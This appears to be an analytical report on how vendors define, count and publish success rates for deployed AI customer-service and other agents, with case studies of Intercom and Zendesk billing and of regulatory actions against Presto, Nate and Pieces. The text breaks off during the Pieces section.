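# Who measures the success of deployed AI agents when the vendor has a stake in the result

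## What counts as success, and who is able to count it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, often by using other software. A customer service agent may read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and reply. The vendor is the company that sells or runs the agent. The customer, which laws often call the deployer, is the organisation that buys and uses it. The end user is the person the agent deals with, such as a caller, patient or passenger. Vendors publish success rates for their agents, and usually the same vendor has defined success, done the counting and kept the records.

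Most of the agents that companies used in 2025 worked under close supervision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of people who build and run 86 deployed systems and on interviews with 20 teams. In 68% of the systems, the agent took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and more than nine in ten served people rather than other software. The survey closed in October 2025, so the step counts have probably risen since.

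Before release, developers typically test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings, without the variety of real users a deployed system has, and that the same system may respond differently when given the same input twice. Agents make this worse because they act over many steps. A tester can judge a model that gives one answer by whether that answer is correct, but El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, ask whether an agent behaved correctly over time and under uncertainty. A bank may have no use for an agent that handles refunds well one day and badly the next, even if its average performance is good.

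Research on AI agents has mostly measured what is easy to test. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents. Technical measures such as accuracy and speed appeared in 83% of them, while economic measures and measures of people's experience with the agent each appeared in 30%. Only 5% followed an agent over time. People may stop using an agent that scores well, and *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that a benchmark cannot detect this. Usage logs record the decline but not the reason for it.

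### Outcomes and proxies

Suppose a bank has charged a woman twice and she calls its voice agent. The outcome is whether she gets her money back. The log records that the agent promised a refund and that the call ended, but not whether the refund arrived. If the vendor counts the call as a success because she did not call again within a week, it is using her silence as a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for an outcome nobody observed. She may have received her money, but she may also have given up, gone to a branch or changed banks.

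Often neither the vendor nor its customer knows whether an agent succeeded. When the customer is a bank, the vendor has the transcript but can't check it against the bank's ledger, and the bank may never do so itself. If the account holder has moved to another bank, the first bank may never learn why.

Pan and colleagues treat coding agents as a rare case because their work can be checked quickly, by compiling the software and running its tests. Even then, passing a test is a proxy for being useful. A team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals had no such signal and learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Most teams rely on human judgement. Of the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% had experts, operators or end users check the agent's work.

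Asking end users is only a partial remedy, because the people who answer are not a representative sample. A participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues warned that people ignore pop-up surveys, or that only the unhappy reply. Users can also be satisfied with a tool that falls short of its goals. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Colorado of a generative AI tool that helped staff gather facts for benefit claims. The staff liked the tool, but it did not save the time that the trial's designers had expected.

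### How a stake enters the figure

A vendor has several reasons to want a high success rate. It helps to sell the agent, and some vendors, such as Intercom and Zendesk, also charge for each conversation their customer service agents resolve. Investors value a company more highly when its product appears to work, and a regulator may restrict an agent that fails too often. Anyone who delegates work to an agent therefore has to consider the provider's interests as well as the agent's behaviour, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) observe in *Teaming Up with AI*.

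A vendor can report accurate numbers and still mislead, because someone must first choose what counts as a success, what total to divide by, who may see the logs, and whether to publish. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine similar choices for driverless cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. They argue more generally that an organisation can accurately record the events it set out to record and still have no support for the claim it wants to make.

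An agent's reported success rate depends on how the vendor defines success. Suppose 100 people bring a problem to an agent. It solves the problem for 40 of them, another 24 leave with the problem unsolved and never come back, and 36 ask for a human. If the vendor counts every conversation that did not go to a human, its success rate is 64%. If it counts only the people who explicitly confirm that the agent helped, and 10 do so, the rate is 10%. Both figures are accurate under their own definitions, but the true rate is 40%.

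The choice of denominator, the total against which successes or failures are counted, can change the result just as much. Suppose that 200 people contacted the company and its software sent the harder half straight to staff. The vendor's 64 successes are 64% of the conversations the agent handled, but 32% of all the people who wanted help. A customer judging how well the agent does its assigned work needs the 64% figure, while one deciding how many staff to keep needs the 32% figure. Failure counts have the same problem. Lin and colleagues note that an agent with more users, or more miles on the road, has more chances to fail, so a count of crashes alone cannot rank two companies.

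Whether anyone else can repeat the calculation depends on access to the logs. The vendor or operator usually has the fullest record, which creates what Lin and colleagues call an access–independence tension, where the people best placed to evaluate the system may also have the most to gain from the result. They argue that many systems could not be rigorously evaluated without the operator, and they do not conclude that an operator's figures are worthless. They would rather have operators disclose their definitions and methods and let others replicate the work.

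Contracts can even bar buyers from testing a system themselves. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school whose licence for a new AI platform prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations, and the vendor may have included it only as boilerplate. But a buyer that had not read the terms closely would have given up the right to test the system.

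Vendors also decide whether to publish their results. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had filled in for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that buy AI systems. The form asked for performance results, but 21 of the 39 gave none. Eighteen of those 21 named a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. Vendors that gave a number tended to base it on "internal" or "proprietary" data (one reported 90% accuracy from internal testing), and none used a public dataset that a buyer could have tried. In interviews, vendors mentioned legal risk and competitors reading their answers. Several also saw the form as a chance to advertise, which is understandable because the coalition posts completed forms in a public, searchable registry.

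A vendor that decides which results to publish can withhold them all or release only the best. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions in private and publishes only the best score will look better than it is, even if every test was fair, because the best score is partly luck.

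A stake in the result can also bias a figure downward. A vendor that must guarantee a minimum rate has reason to promise a low one, and a vendor selling an upgrade gains from a poor score for the old version. A customer that pays per success saves money whenever a success goes uncounted. Figures can also come out too low without anyone intending it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployment in which a change in the mix of human reviewers hid a real improvement in the agent. The improvement became clearer once the researchers adjusted for who had done the reviewing, and it was consistent with a drop in support tickets about the agent's work over the same period.

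### The reported rate

A little algebra shows how far a lenient definition can carry a figure. Let p be the true success rate. Let b be the false success rate, the share of real failures that the measure counts as successes. If the measure also counts every real success, then

reported rate = p + b(1 − p).

The first term, p, is the share of real successes. The second is the share of real failures, 1 − p, multiplied by b, the fraction of those failures that the vendor counts as successes. With p = 0.40 and b = 0.40, the reported rate is 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.64. These values match the earlier example of 100 people, in which the vendor counts 24 of the 60 failures as successes because the person went quiet.

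The formula is a special case of a standard relation that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for AI models that grade other models' work. The full version also accounts for missed successes. If the measure caught only 90% of the real successes, the reported rate in the example would drop to 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, still well above the true rate of 0.40.

A reader who sees only a reported success rate of 64% cannot tell a mediocre agent with a lenient count from a better agent with a strict one, because swapping p (the true success rate) and b (the share of failures counted as successes) leaves the reported rate unchanged. Someone who knows b can calculate p = (reported rate − b) / (1 − b). Estimating b requires both the logs and the outcomes, because somebody has to sample conversations, find out what really happened to each person, and check how many of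 the failures the vendor counted as successes. If b is 1, the reported rate is 100% whatever the true rate, so p cannot be recovered. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of an AI judge that marks every answer correct.

An automatic check can miss many defects without anyone intending it to. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-and-drink ordering agent from their own company, Lumivate. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the agent's automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. Faults across the whole study included items in the basket that nobody had ordered and orders that went through without a clear confirmation. The check missed so much because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. An AI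 judge also graded the conversations and recorded a suspected bug in 125 of one set of 220, but the developers had never connected its grades to the check. The researchers' access to the transcripts made these findings possible, and their decision to publish them is some evidence that a vendor's stake does not dictate what its staff report.

Suppose the vendor charges one dollar for each counted success. It earns $64 from the 100 conversations, including $24 for failures. If it tightens its count until b is 0.10, the reported rate falls to 0.46 and it loses $18, more than a quarter of its income, in addition to the cost of the extra checking. If it instead leaves b unchanged and improves the agent so that it really solves 50 problems in 100, its income rises to $70. Loosening the definition until b is 0.50 would also bring in $70, probably at much lower cost.

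So a vendor paid per success has little direct reason to lower b. It may have indirect reasons, because customers who notice may leave, demand refunds or sue. How strong those reasons are depends on whether anyone outside the company can find out what b is.

### Who else could count

The customer is the natural choice to count successes. It has refunds, repeat calls and complaints in its own records, and it can often connect them to the agent's conversations if the contract allows. But its staff have conflicting interests. The finance department wants a lower count because that means a smaller bill, while the manager who chose the agent, or who has already cut jobs because of it, wants a higher one.

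Public bodies can choose measures that favour them even when no fee is at stake. After a 1993 law required US federal agencies to set goals and report on them, commentators cited by Ho and colleagues found that agencies chose goals they could reliably meet. The Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo had exceeded its target on every measure. The measures included uptime and the value of the drugs seized, but not accuracy or false alarms.

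A third-party auditor checks the vendor's claims and is neither vendor nor customer. It has no product to defend, but if the vendor pays its fees, it has a reason to favor the vendor, a risk that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls evaluator capture. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. It also recommends letting auditors report "insufficient evidence" as a finding in its own right, so that a vendor cannot pass by withholding records.

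Regulators can compel a vendor to hand over those records, which no one else on this list has the right to do. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators often lack the expertise to use them, though it also proposes its own method to fill that gap. A regulator that has already approved an agent also has a reason to defend that decision, and one under political pressure to attract the industry may not investigate closely.

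End users know better than anyone whether their refund arrived, but each sees only one case and cannot learn how many others there were. Some will exaggerate in the hope of compensation. Many more will say nothing, because complaining takes too long or because, as research that Rao and colleagues cite suggests, they do not know they can.

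## Intercom and Zendesk: customer service agents billed by the resolved conversation

Intercom and Zendesk sell customer service software. Vendors of such software long charged by the seat, a fee for each staff member who logs in. An AI agent takes up no seat, and the more it handles, the fewer staff a business needs. Both companies therefore also charge for what the agent gets done, known as outcome-based pricing. They charge mainly by the resolution, a conversation in which the vendor counts the end user's problem as solved by the agent. This pricing is still uncommon: Tom Coshow of the research firm Gartner told CIO Dive that 19% of companies buying services use it, and called its growth "more buzz than reality".

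### What Intercom charges for

Intercom charges customers $49 a month for its agent, Fin. This covers the first 50 resolutions, and each further outcome costs $0.99. A resolution can be confirmed or assumed, and Intercom charges the same for both. In a confirmed resolution, the end user replies to Fin's last answer with something like "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the end user leaves without asking for more help, and Intercom counts the conversation as solved after 24 hours of silence.

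Suppose a customer asks Fin, Intercom's agent, where his parcel from a shop is. If Fin only returns his greeting, Intercom charges nothing. It also charges nothing if Fin asks for his order number and he never replies, because Fin's last message was a question. If Fin tells him that the parcel will arrive tomorrow and he closes the window, the shop owes $0.99. Intercom cancels the charge if he asks for a human, or if he later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. But if the parcel never comes and he phones the shop instead, the shop still owes the $0.99 because he has not returned to the conversation.

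Not charging for silence after a question removes some false successes, because a person who leaves before Fin answers cannot have learned anything from it. If the person leaves after Fin answers, the log looks the same whether the answer was right or useless. Intercom tells customers that an end user who leaves in frustration after an answer counts as an assumed resolution, billed at $0.99. There is no charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the person to staff, and Intercom advises customers to set up rules that make Fin do this. Customers who follow that advice probably pay Intercom less. Intercom also promises that a customer will "never be charged for an outcome that didn't happen", which is true only if a frustrated user's departure counts as an outcome.

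For small customers, the flat fee weakens the link between payment and results. A shop for which Fin resolves five conversations in a month pays $49, or $9.80 each, and loses the 45 it did not use. (Intercom also gives a price of $99.50 for 100 resolutions, which is a dollar more than its own rates produce.)

In March 2026 Intercom began charging $0.99 for a "Procedure handoff", in which Fin does part of a task and then passes it to staff, as the customer configured it to. Fin may gather the details and update another system before handing over, work from which Intercom had previously earned nothing. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that some customers want a person to approve the last step of a sensitive task, such as a billing dispute. Craig Durr, an analyst at The Collab Collective, describes the vendor's difficulty in TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits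 a measurement problem*. An agent that has verified the caller and found the order may cut a staff member's work from 15 minutes to two, but a vendor that charges only for full resolutions earns nothing for it.

Durr's point is fair, but the new charge is for completed steps. When Fin hands over, nobody yet knows whether the end user's dispute will end well, and the employee who takes over may have to undo what Fin did. The charge also depends on where the customer wrote the instruction. A handoff under a Procedure's instructions costs $0.99, while one under the customer's general escalation rules is free.

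Intercom did not change how it calculates its published resolution rate when it made this change, so customers pay for planned handoffs, but those handoffs do not raise the rate. The rate averaged 67% across customers in March 2026, when more than 7,000 teams used Fin, and Intercom reported that it had risen every month. The announcement does not split the 67% into confirmed and assumed resolutions. The confirmed share would be a rough minimum for the true rate, since few people will write that their problem is solved when it isn't.

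### One customer's recount

A customer can check some of this by reading its own conversations. bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's community forum, did so for four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 of them, and Intercom's software had marked 16 as resolved by Fin, a rate of 40%. The poster judged that Fin had not solved the problem in 9 of the 16. That leaves 7 real resolutions in 40 tickets, or 17.5%. (The post gives 12.5%, which would be 5 in 40.)

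If Fin solved none of the 24 tickets that the software left unmarked, it failed on 33 tickets in total, including the 9 that the software wrongly counted as successes. The false success rate is then 9 out of 33, or 27%. Putting this and the real success rate of 17.5% into the earlier formula for the reported rate gives the 40% on the dashboard. If Intercom billed $0.99 for each of the 16 tickets counted as successes, the customer paid $15.84 for 7 solved problems, or $2.26 each.

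This is one small customer's own count, made by someone already annoyed with the measure. With only 33 failures, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 15% to 44%, rather than the 27% observed. The poster also seems to have treated a reply from staff as a sign that Fin had failed, asking why anyone would write to an end user in the same chat except to solve the problem, but staff may sometimes write only to add a detail or be polite. The post is still informative because its author could read what came after Fin's answer.

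The poster believed that Intercom had at least stopped charging for such tickets. At an event on 21 May 2025, Intercom had announced that if a member of staff replied after Fin, the conversation would not count as a resolution and the customer would not pay. An Intercom employee corrected this on the forum, explaining that Intercom bills when the end user gets an answer and does not ask for more help, whether or not staff reply. The poster objected that Intercom had shown the opposite on a huge slide beside its chief product officer. The employee apologised for the mistake and wrote that Intercom was considering changes to how it measures resolutions. Under Fin's current rules, Intercom still charges if staff join a conversation without the end user having asked for help.

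Another forum member guessed that the rule exists because, if any reply from staff cancelled the charge, a customer could have staff send a line after every good answer and never pay. Intercom therefore has reason not to rely on a signal that its customers control. But its own rule treats silence as a resolution, so the customer pays whenever a disappointed person leaves without replying.

### Zendesk's 72 hours and its AI check

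Zendesk began charging per automated resolution in August 2024, according to *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026, in *Fortune*). Customers pay $1.50 for each resolution they buy in advance and $2 for each additional one. Zendesk waits longer than Intercom and adds a second test. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a large language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfied the end user's request. Zendesk bills only for conversations that pass.

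Zendesk's rules were looser before May 2026. For ordinary chat agents, an earlier description from Zendesk required the AI evaluation to confirm that the agent's response was relevant, though a relevant response may not solve the customer's problem. Under Zendesk's older billing rules, certain automatic email replies, sent after software sorted incoming messages by language or mood, counted as resolutions without any AI check if nobody wrote back within 72 hours. Zendesk stopped charging for those in May 2026. The older rules also treated one person's visits through different channels or devices as separate interactions, so if someone abandoned a chat and then sent an email, the chat could look like a success and the email like a new problem.

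When Zendesk introduced the measure, customers found many false successes and posted their counts beneath the announcement on its forum, Shawna11's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024). One wrote that about 60% of the automated resolutions were conversations that people had simply left. Another expected a bill for 2,100 resolutions over a period in which 401 end users had said their problem was solved. That customer reviewed 192 of the counted conversations and judged at least 40% bad enough to need a serious talk with the employee if a human had written them. A third customer accepted only about 10% of the resolutions as genuine.

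Those customers were facing a price rise, each used their own standard, and their counts come from a trial period before Zendesk began billing this way. The 401 confirmations are also a minimum, because many satisfied people close a chat without saying so. But Zendesk staff replied in May 2024 that they had found false positives, including conversations that ended with the agent failing to understand the request, and had released a fix that week. The complaints therefore changed the count, at least in the most obvious cases.

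The AI check reads only the text of a conversation, so even a better model could not tell whether a promised refund arrived. Zendesk also runs the check itself and decides how strict it is, and it loses a fee of up to $2 on each conversation that fails. To its credit, it built a check that can fail conversations. But its definition of the tiers gives no error rate for the model, so a customer cannot use the count to estimate how many conversations were actually resolved.

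Suppose that 500 conversations end in silence and the model passes 350 of them, so Zendesk bills for 350. If the agent solved 300, and the model passed 270 of those along with 80 of the 200 failures, the customer pays for 80 failures and gets 30 successes free. If the agent solved 420, and the model passed 340 of those along with 10 of the 80 failures, the customer pays for 10 failures and gets 80 successes free. The customer would have to find out what happened to a sample of end users to tell which case it was in.

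### The change of 18 May 2026

Until May 2026 Zendesk used one count for two purposes. The resolutions that it billed for were also the ones in the automated resolution rate on each customer's dashboard. Zendesk (2026) then announced that it would separate the two from 18 May. It now sorts every conversation into one of four groups:

- unassisted, where the agent offered only small talk or system messages;
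- assisted escalation, where the agent helped but a human finished the job;
- contained resolution, where the agent handled a real request and no human stepped in;
- verified resolution, where the agent handled a real request and the AI check passed it.

The old rate was

verified / (unassisted + escalated + contained + verified),

and the new rate is

(contained + verified) / (unassisted + escalated + contained + verified).

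Zendesk warned customers that their rate might go up as a result, but it still bills only for verified resolutions. An invented log of 1,000 conversations, with each verified resolution billed at $1.50, illustrates the size of the effect.

| Group | Conversations | In the old rate | In the new rate | Billed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 200 | no | no | no |
| Escalated to staff | 300 | no | no | no |
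| Contained | 150 | no | yes | no |
| Verified | 350 | yes | yes | yes |
| Result | 1,000 | 35% | 50% | $525 |

The rate has risen from 35% to 50%, although the agent has not improved and the bill has not changed. The extra 150 conversations are the ones that did not pass the AI check. Zendesk did not count such conversations as automated under the older rules for its advanced agents. It now calls them resolutions, even though its own model could not confirm that the end user's request was met.

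Zendesk's stated reason is that customers need a clearer view of how much work their agents handle. The wider count does help a manager planning next month's shifts, who wants to know how many real requests the agent handled without staff. That number is 500 whether or not the customers were happy. Zendesk also left the 200 unassisted conversations in the denominator. Excluding them would have raised the two rates to 44% and 62.5%, so Zendesk did not choose the most flattering formula available. The main problem is the word "resolution", which readers will take to mean that the customer's problem was solved.

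The new formula also makes a looser check harder to notice. Suppose Zendesk changed its model so that 50 of the 150 contained conversations passed. Under the old formula, the rate would have risen from 35% to 40% along with the bill, and a manager might have asked why. Now the rate stays at 50% while the bill rises by $75, and the cause is visible only in the split between contained and verified conversations.

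Zendesk also recalculated past results, applying the new groups to conversations from up to two years earlier. This prevents a false jump in customers' charts in May 2026, but a manager who reported 35% for March would later find 50% for that month. Customers can still work out the old rate because the dashboard shows contained and verified resolutions separately. People outside the company usually see only a headline number. Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, told Tutova that AI agents resolve 80 to 90% of interactions at its most advanced customers, and a reader of the interview cannot tell whether that includes contained conversations.

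In the same month, Zendesk (2026) introduced an itemised table of the resolutions that make up each customer's usage, showing the ticket number, type of automation and time for each. The data start on 4 March 2026, and Zendesk keeps them for up to two years. Some entries have no ticket number, for instance when the customer has not turned on tickets for AI conversations. The product's newer version also shows which group Zendesk put each conversation in and why. Customers who doubt a charge can now open the conversation and dispute the charge, which the forum posters of 2024 had found hard to do.

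### What other sellers bill for

Prices for a "resolution" are hard to compare because no standard defines one. Durr cites $0.99 at Intercom, $1.50 or $2 at Zendesk, and $0.50 at HubSpot, which halved its price from $1. By bosbeest's count, Intercom's Fin cost $2.26 for each problem it solved, more than Zendesk's highest list price. Zendesk's price per solved problem would also rise if the count excluded false successes. A buyer who chose by list price alone could easily pick the agent that costs more per solved problem.

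Some vendors charge for work regardless of whether the customer was satisfied. In the 2024 forum thread, Zendesk defended its model by pointing out that many rivals charged for every interaction with a bot, however it ended. Interactions are easy to count, but charging for them gives the vendor no direct reward for solving anything. Pegasystems, which sells software for automating office work, charges a fixed fee for each completed case, such as an insurance claim or a payment dispute. Its chief operating officer, Ken Stillwell, told CIO Dive that pricing based on completed work "cannot be disputed". A closed claim leaves a firmer record than a chat in which the customer stopped replying, but an agent can close a claim with the wrong decision.

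Zendesk is now moving to a broader billing unit. Its new plan, Zendesk Unlimited, has no seat fees and charges from $0.99 for each issue resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both", as Tutova reports. The plan is in early access, and the older plans remain on sale. Zendesk's president, Chris Donato, told CIO Dive that under the older plans the company does not count a conversation if the AI agent solves 90% of the problem and a human does the rest. Under Unlimited, it can count that conversation, and even one handled entirely by staff. The fee then works more like a charge for using the software, and Zendesk loses less when its agent fails, provided the customer's staff succeed. Zendesk still decides what counts, since it says in its press release of November 2026 that it "evaluates each outcome for quality and completeness".

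### Whether payment by result aligns interests

The vendors' main defence is that they earn money only when the agent works. Intercom wrote in March 2026 that charging per resolution had aligned its incentives with its customers', because its revenue depended on Fin's performance. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* repeats the argument, as analysts often do. Some buyers agree. Paul Fisher, chief information officer of Seton Hall University, pays an outside help desk for every call or chat, and told CIO Dive that paying by outcome would encourage a supplier to "get it right".

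This is correct compared with payment per call. A help desk that charges per call earns a second fee when it fails to solve a problem and the person calls again. Intercom earns at most one fee per conversation and refunds it if the person returns to that conversation with the same problem. A vendor that improves its agent will also usually sell more resolutions, so it has a real incentive to do so.

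Charging per resolved conversation aligns the vendor's interests with the buyer's only for failures that somebody reports. Intercom and Zendesk lose the fee when an end user asks for a human. If the user gives up instead, Intercom keeps the fee, and Zendesk keeps it if the AI check passes the text. Coshow suggests that buyers ask why they should bother with outcome-based pricing if the vendor takes on no risk. Both vendors do take on risk, but mostly from people who complain. They would profit from an agent that gave wrong answers so conclusively that people stopped asking, though I know of no evidence in their published rules or the forum complaints that either has built one on purpose.

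Vendors can also answer that customers are free to read the conversations and to leave. Both checks help to some extent. The forum posts show customers finding errors in transcripts, and one Zendesk customer wrote in 2024 that the new pricing was forcing the company to consider rival offers seriously. But if an employee on $24 an hour needs three minutes to read a transcript, each one costs $1.20 to check, more than the $0.99 charge. Checking a sample is far cheaper, and a customer can compare the sample with its own records of repeat calls and refunds. Durr points out that the vendors all use stand-ins for resolution, such as no reply or no escalation, so a customer that switches may only exchange one stand-in for another.

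A customer may not even want to find the silent failures. Suppose an enquiry costs a company $6 when staff handle it. If an end user gives up after a bad answer from Fin, the company pays Intercom $0.99 and saves $5.01. The company eventually loses if that person takes their business elsewhere, but people cannot easily leave a landlord, or an insurer in the middle of a claim. In such cases the vendor and its customer can both be content with the arrangement while the end user's problem goes unsolved.

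An independent party could settle much of this by asking end users, some days later, whether the agent had solved their problem. Zendesk's own survey, which it cited when it launched Unlimited, asked what people want from customer service, so it cannot be used to check a resolution rate. It found that 84% of consumers want human help to be available at all times, and that 52% are comfortable relying on personal AI assistants for everyday tasks.

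### California's rule on reaching a person

From 1 January 2027, a California law (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026) will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give Californian customers a simple way to request a human during regular business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. It may not present a chatbot as a human. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handoff into their products.

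The rule doesn't address resolution rates, but it could make them more accurate, because a request for a human cancels an assumed resolution. In the earlier example of 100 people, 24 left in silence with their problem unsolved, and the vendor reported a rate of 64%. If 12 of those 24 had found an easy way to ask for a person and used it, the reported rate would have been 52%, closer to the true 40%, and the vendor would have lost 12 fees. People who believe a wrong answer would still leave without asking, and the vendor would count them as successes.

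Enforcement may be weak. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, and the penalty is at most $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Consumer reporting agencies are exempt, and so are hospitals for most of their dealings with patients. While the bill was before the legislature, CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of businesses, objected that it was unclear how the Attorney General would measure and audit a good-faith effort. The final text accepts "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that a business designs to achieve compliance.

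Earlier drafts went further. One set the limit at five minutes, required companies to run a complaints process for people who could not reach a human, and let the Attorney General write detailed regulations. Legislators removed all three provisions. The complaints process would have created a record of people whom the agent failed and who could not get past it. The enacted law does not require businesses to keep such a record, or to report how many people asked for a human and how long they waited.

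## Presto Voice, Nate and Pieces: published rates that authorities challenged

Customers of Intercom and Zendesk can read the conversations they are billed for. Investors usually can't, and neither can a hospital or restaurant chain that is still deciding what to buy, so they depend on the rates in a vendor's presentations and advertisements. If such a rate looks wrong, an authority may be able to demand the company's internal records. US authorities have investigated Presto Automation, which sold a voice agent for drive-through restaurants; Nate, whose shopping app supposedly completed purchases by itself; and Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records.

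### Presto's non-intervention rate

Presto made payment tablets for restaurant tables before it turned to Presto Voice, an agent that takes spoken drive-through orders. It joined the Nasdaq in September 2022 by merging with a listed shell company, in a deal that raised about $55.5 million from investors. In investor presentations between January 2022 and January 2023, Presto reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest voice customer's restaurants. In the last presentation, it also claimed "non-intervention" rates consistently above 95%. Presto used the two terms interchangeably.

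The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, found that both terms covered orders that people had helped with, though most readers would take either term to mean that no one had. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), Presto counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in. The rate left out help from workers Presto had hired abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India.

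Presto began installing the first version of its own technology in September 2022. The software transcribed the driver's words and displayed them to one of these workers, who entered the order into the restaurant's system. The software then read a confirmation back to the driver. Workers had to enter every order in this version. A more advanced version, on trial at a few restaurants from June 2023, could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70%.

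If success means the software took an order without human help, the first version's true success rate was zero, and its reported rate equals its false success rate. A 95% non-intervention rate for that version would consist entirely of orders that a person had entered.

The rate was useful to restaurant managers, who want to know how often the crew must stop cooking to take an order and may not care whether software or a worker in Manila handled the rest. Investors have to care, because Presto had to pay those workers and presumably needed more of them with each restaurant it added. The 95% figure was flattering even for a manager's purposes, since Presto disclosed in December 2023 that the rate averaged 85% across restaurants using its own technology and that only some reached 95%.

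In October 2022 a Presto executive warned colleagues against using "automation rate" with customers because the term "infers no supervision which isn't true". In January 2023 another objected that Presto was giving investors a figure of over 95% when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns. Yet Presto had no set process for reviewing its filings, and nobody there was formally responsible for their accuracy. The main violation the SEC found requires only negligence, so the order does not establish that anyone set out to deceive investors.

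Some of the completion rates Presto published came from a supplier, Hi Auto, and Presto did not verify them. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on Hi Auto's technology. Presto's executives knew that people supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, but the SEC found that the company did not understand in detail how much. Presto probably could not have explained the rates to an investor. The SEC made no finding against Hi Auto in its order.

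Presto corrected its disclosures between October and December 2023, after it learned of the investigation. Until then, an analyst who covered the shares had understood the rates to exclude any human help, on site or off. In January 2025 Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered the company to stop violating the securities laws but imposed no fine, after considering its finances, its cooperation and the changes it had made. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months before the settlement.

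### Nate's automation rate

Nate promised an app that would let people buy from any online shop with a single tap, with AI selecting the size, entering the address and payment details, and confirming the purchase. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Its announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that Saniger told investors the app was fully automated except in certain "edge cases", and raised more than $40 million partly through such claims. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

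Nate apparently tracked its automation rate. Prosecutors describe an "automation rate dashboard". Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told employees to keep the rate secret, saying the data was a trade secret. The SEC's civil *Complaint* (2025), filed against him on the day of the criminal charges, cites a June 2021 message in which an employee told him the automation rate was "essentially zero".

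In February 2020, an employee of a venture capital fund asked how often a human needed to get involved. Saniger allegedly answered that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and exceeded 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target users, excluding failures such as rejected cards and out-of-stock items. Those exclusions are reasonable when judging the automation alone, but if contractors were completing virtually all orders manually at the time, as the SEC alleges, no set of exclusions could have raised the automation's success rate to 93%.

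The same employee had also tried the app, and the purchase appeared to succeed. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors, so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. Checking outcomes would expose many of the false resolutions at Intercom or Zendesk, but it would not have helped here, because a buyer who receives the right shoes can't tell whether software or a contractor ordered them.

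According to the SEC, Nate automated a significant portion of purchases from autumn 2021, but with simple bots that worked only on the websites they had been built for. In June 2022 an article in *The Information*, a technology news site, cast doubt on the company's use of AI. Nate then failed to complete its next fundraising round and closed in January 2023.

These remain allegations. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports. *The First Real Test* (June 2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described both cases as still in their early stages. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November. The SEC's case had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger in Spain. Quinn Emanuel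 considers this the first case about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement, so a verdict would show how well the government's theory holds up when a defendant contests it.

### Pieces and its severe hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts clinical summaries and notes for hospital staff. The dispute was over how often its AI produced serious hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number.

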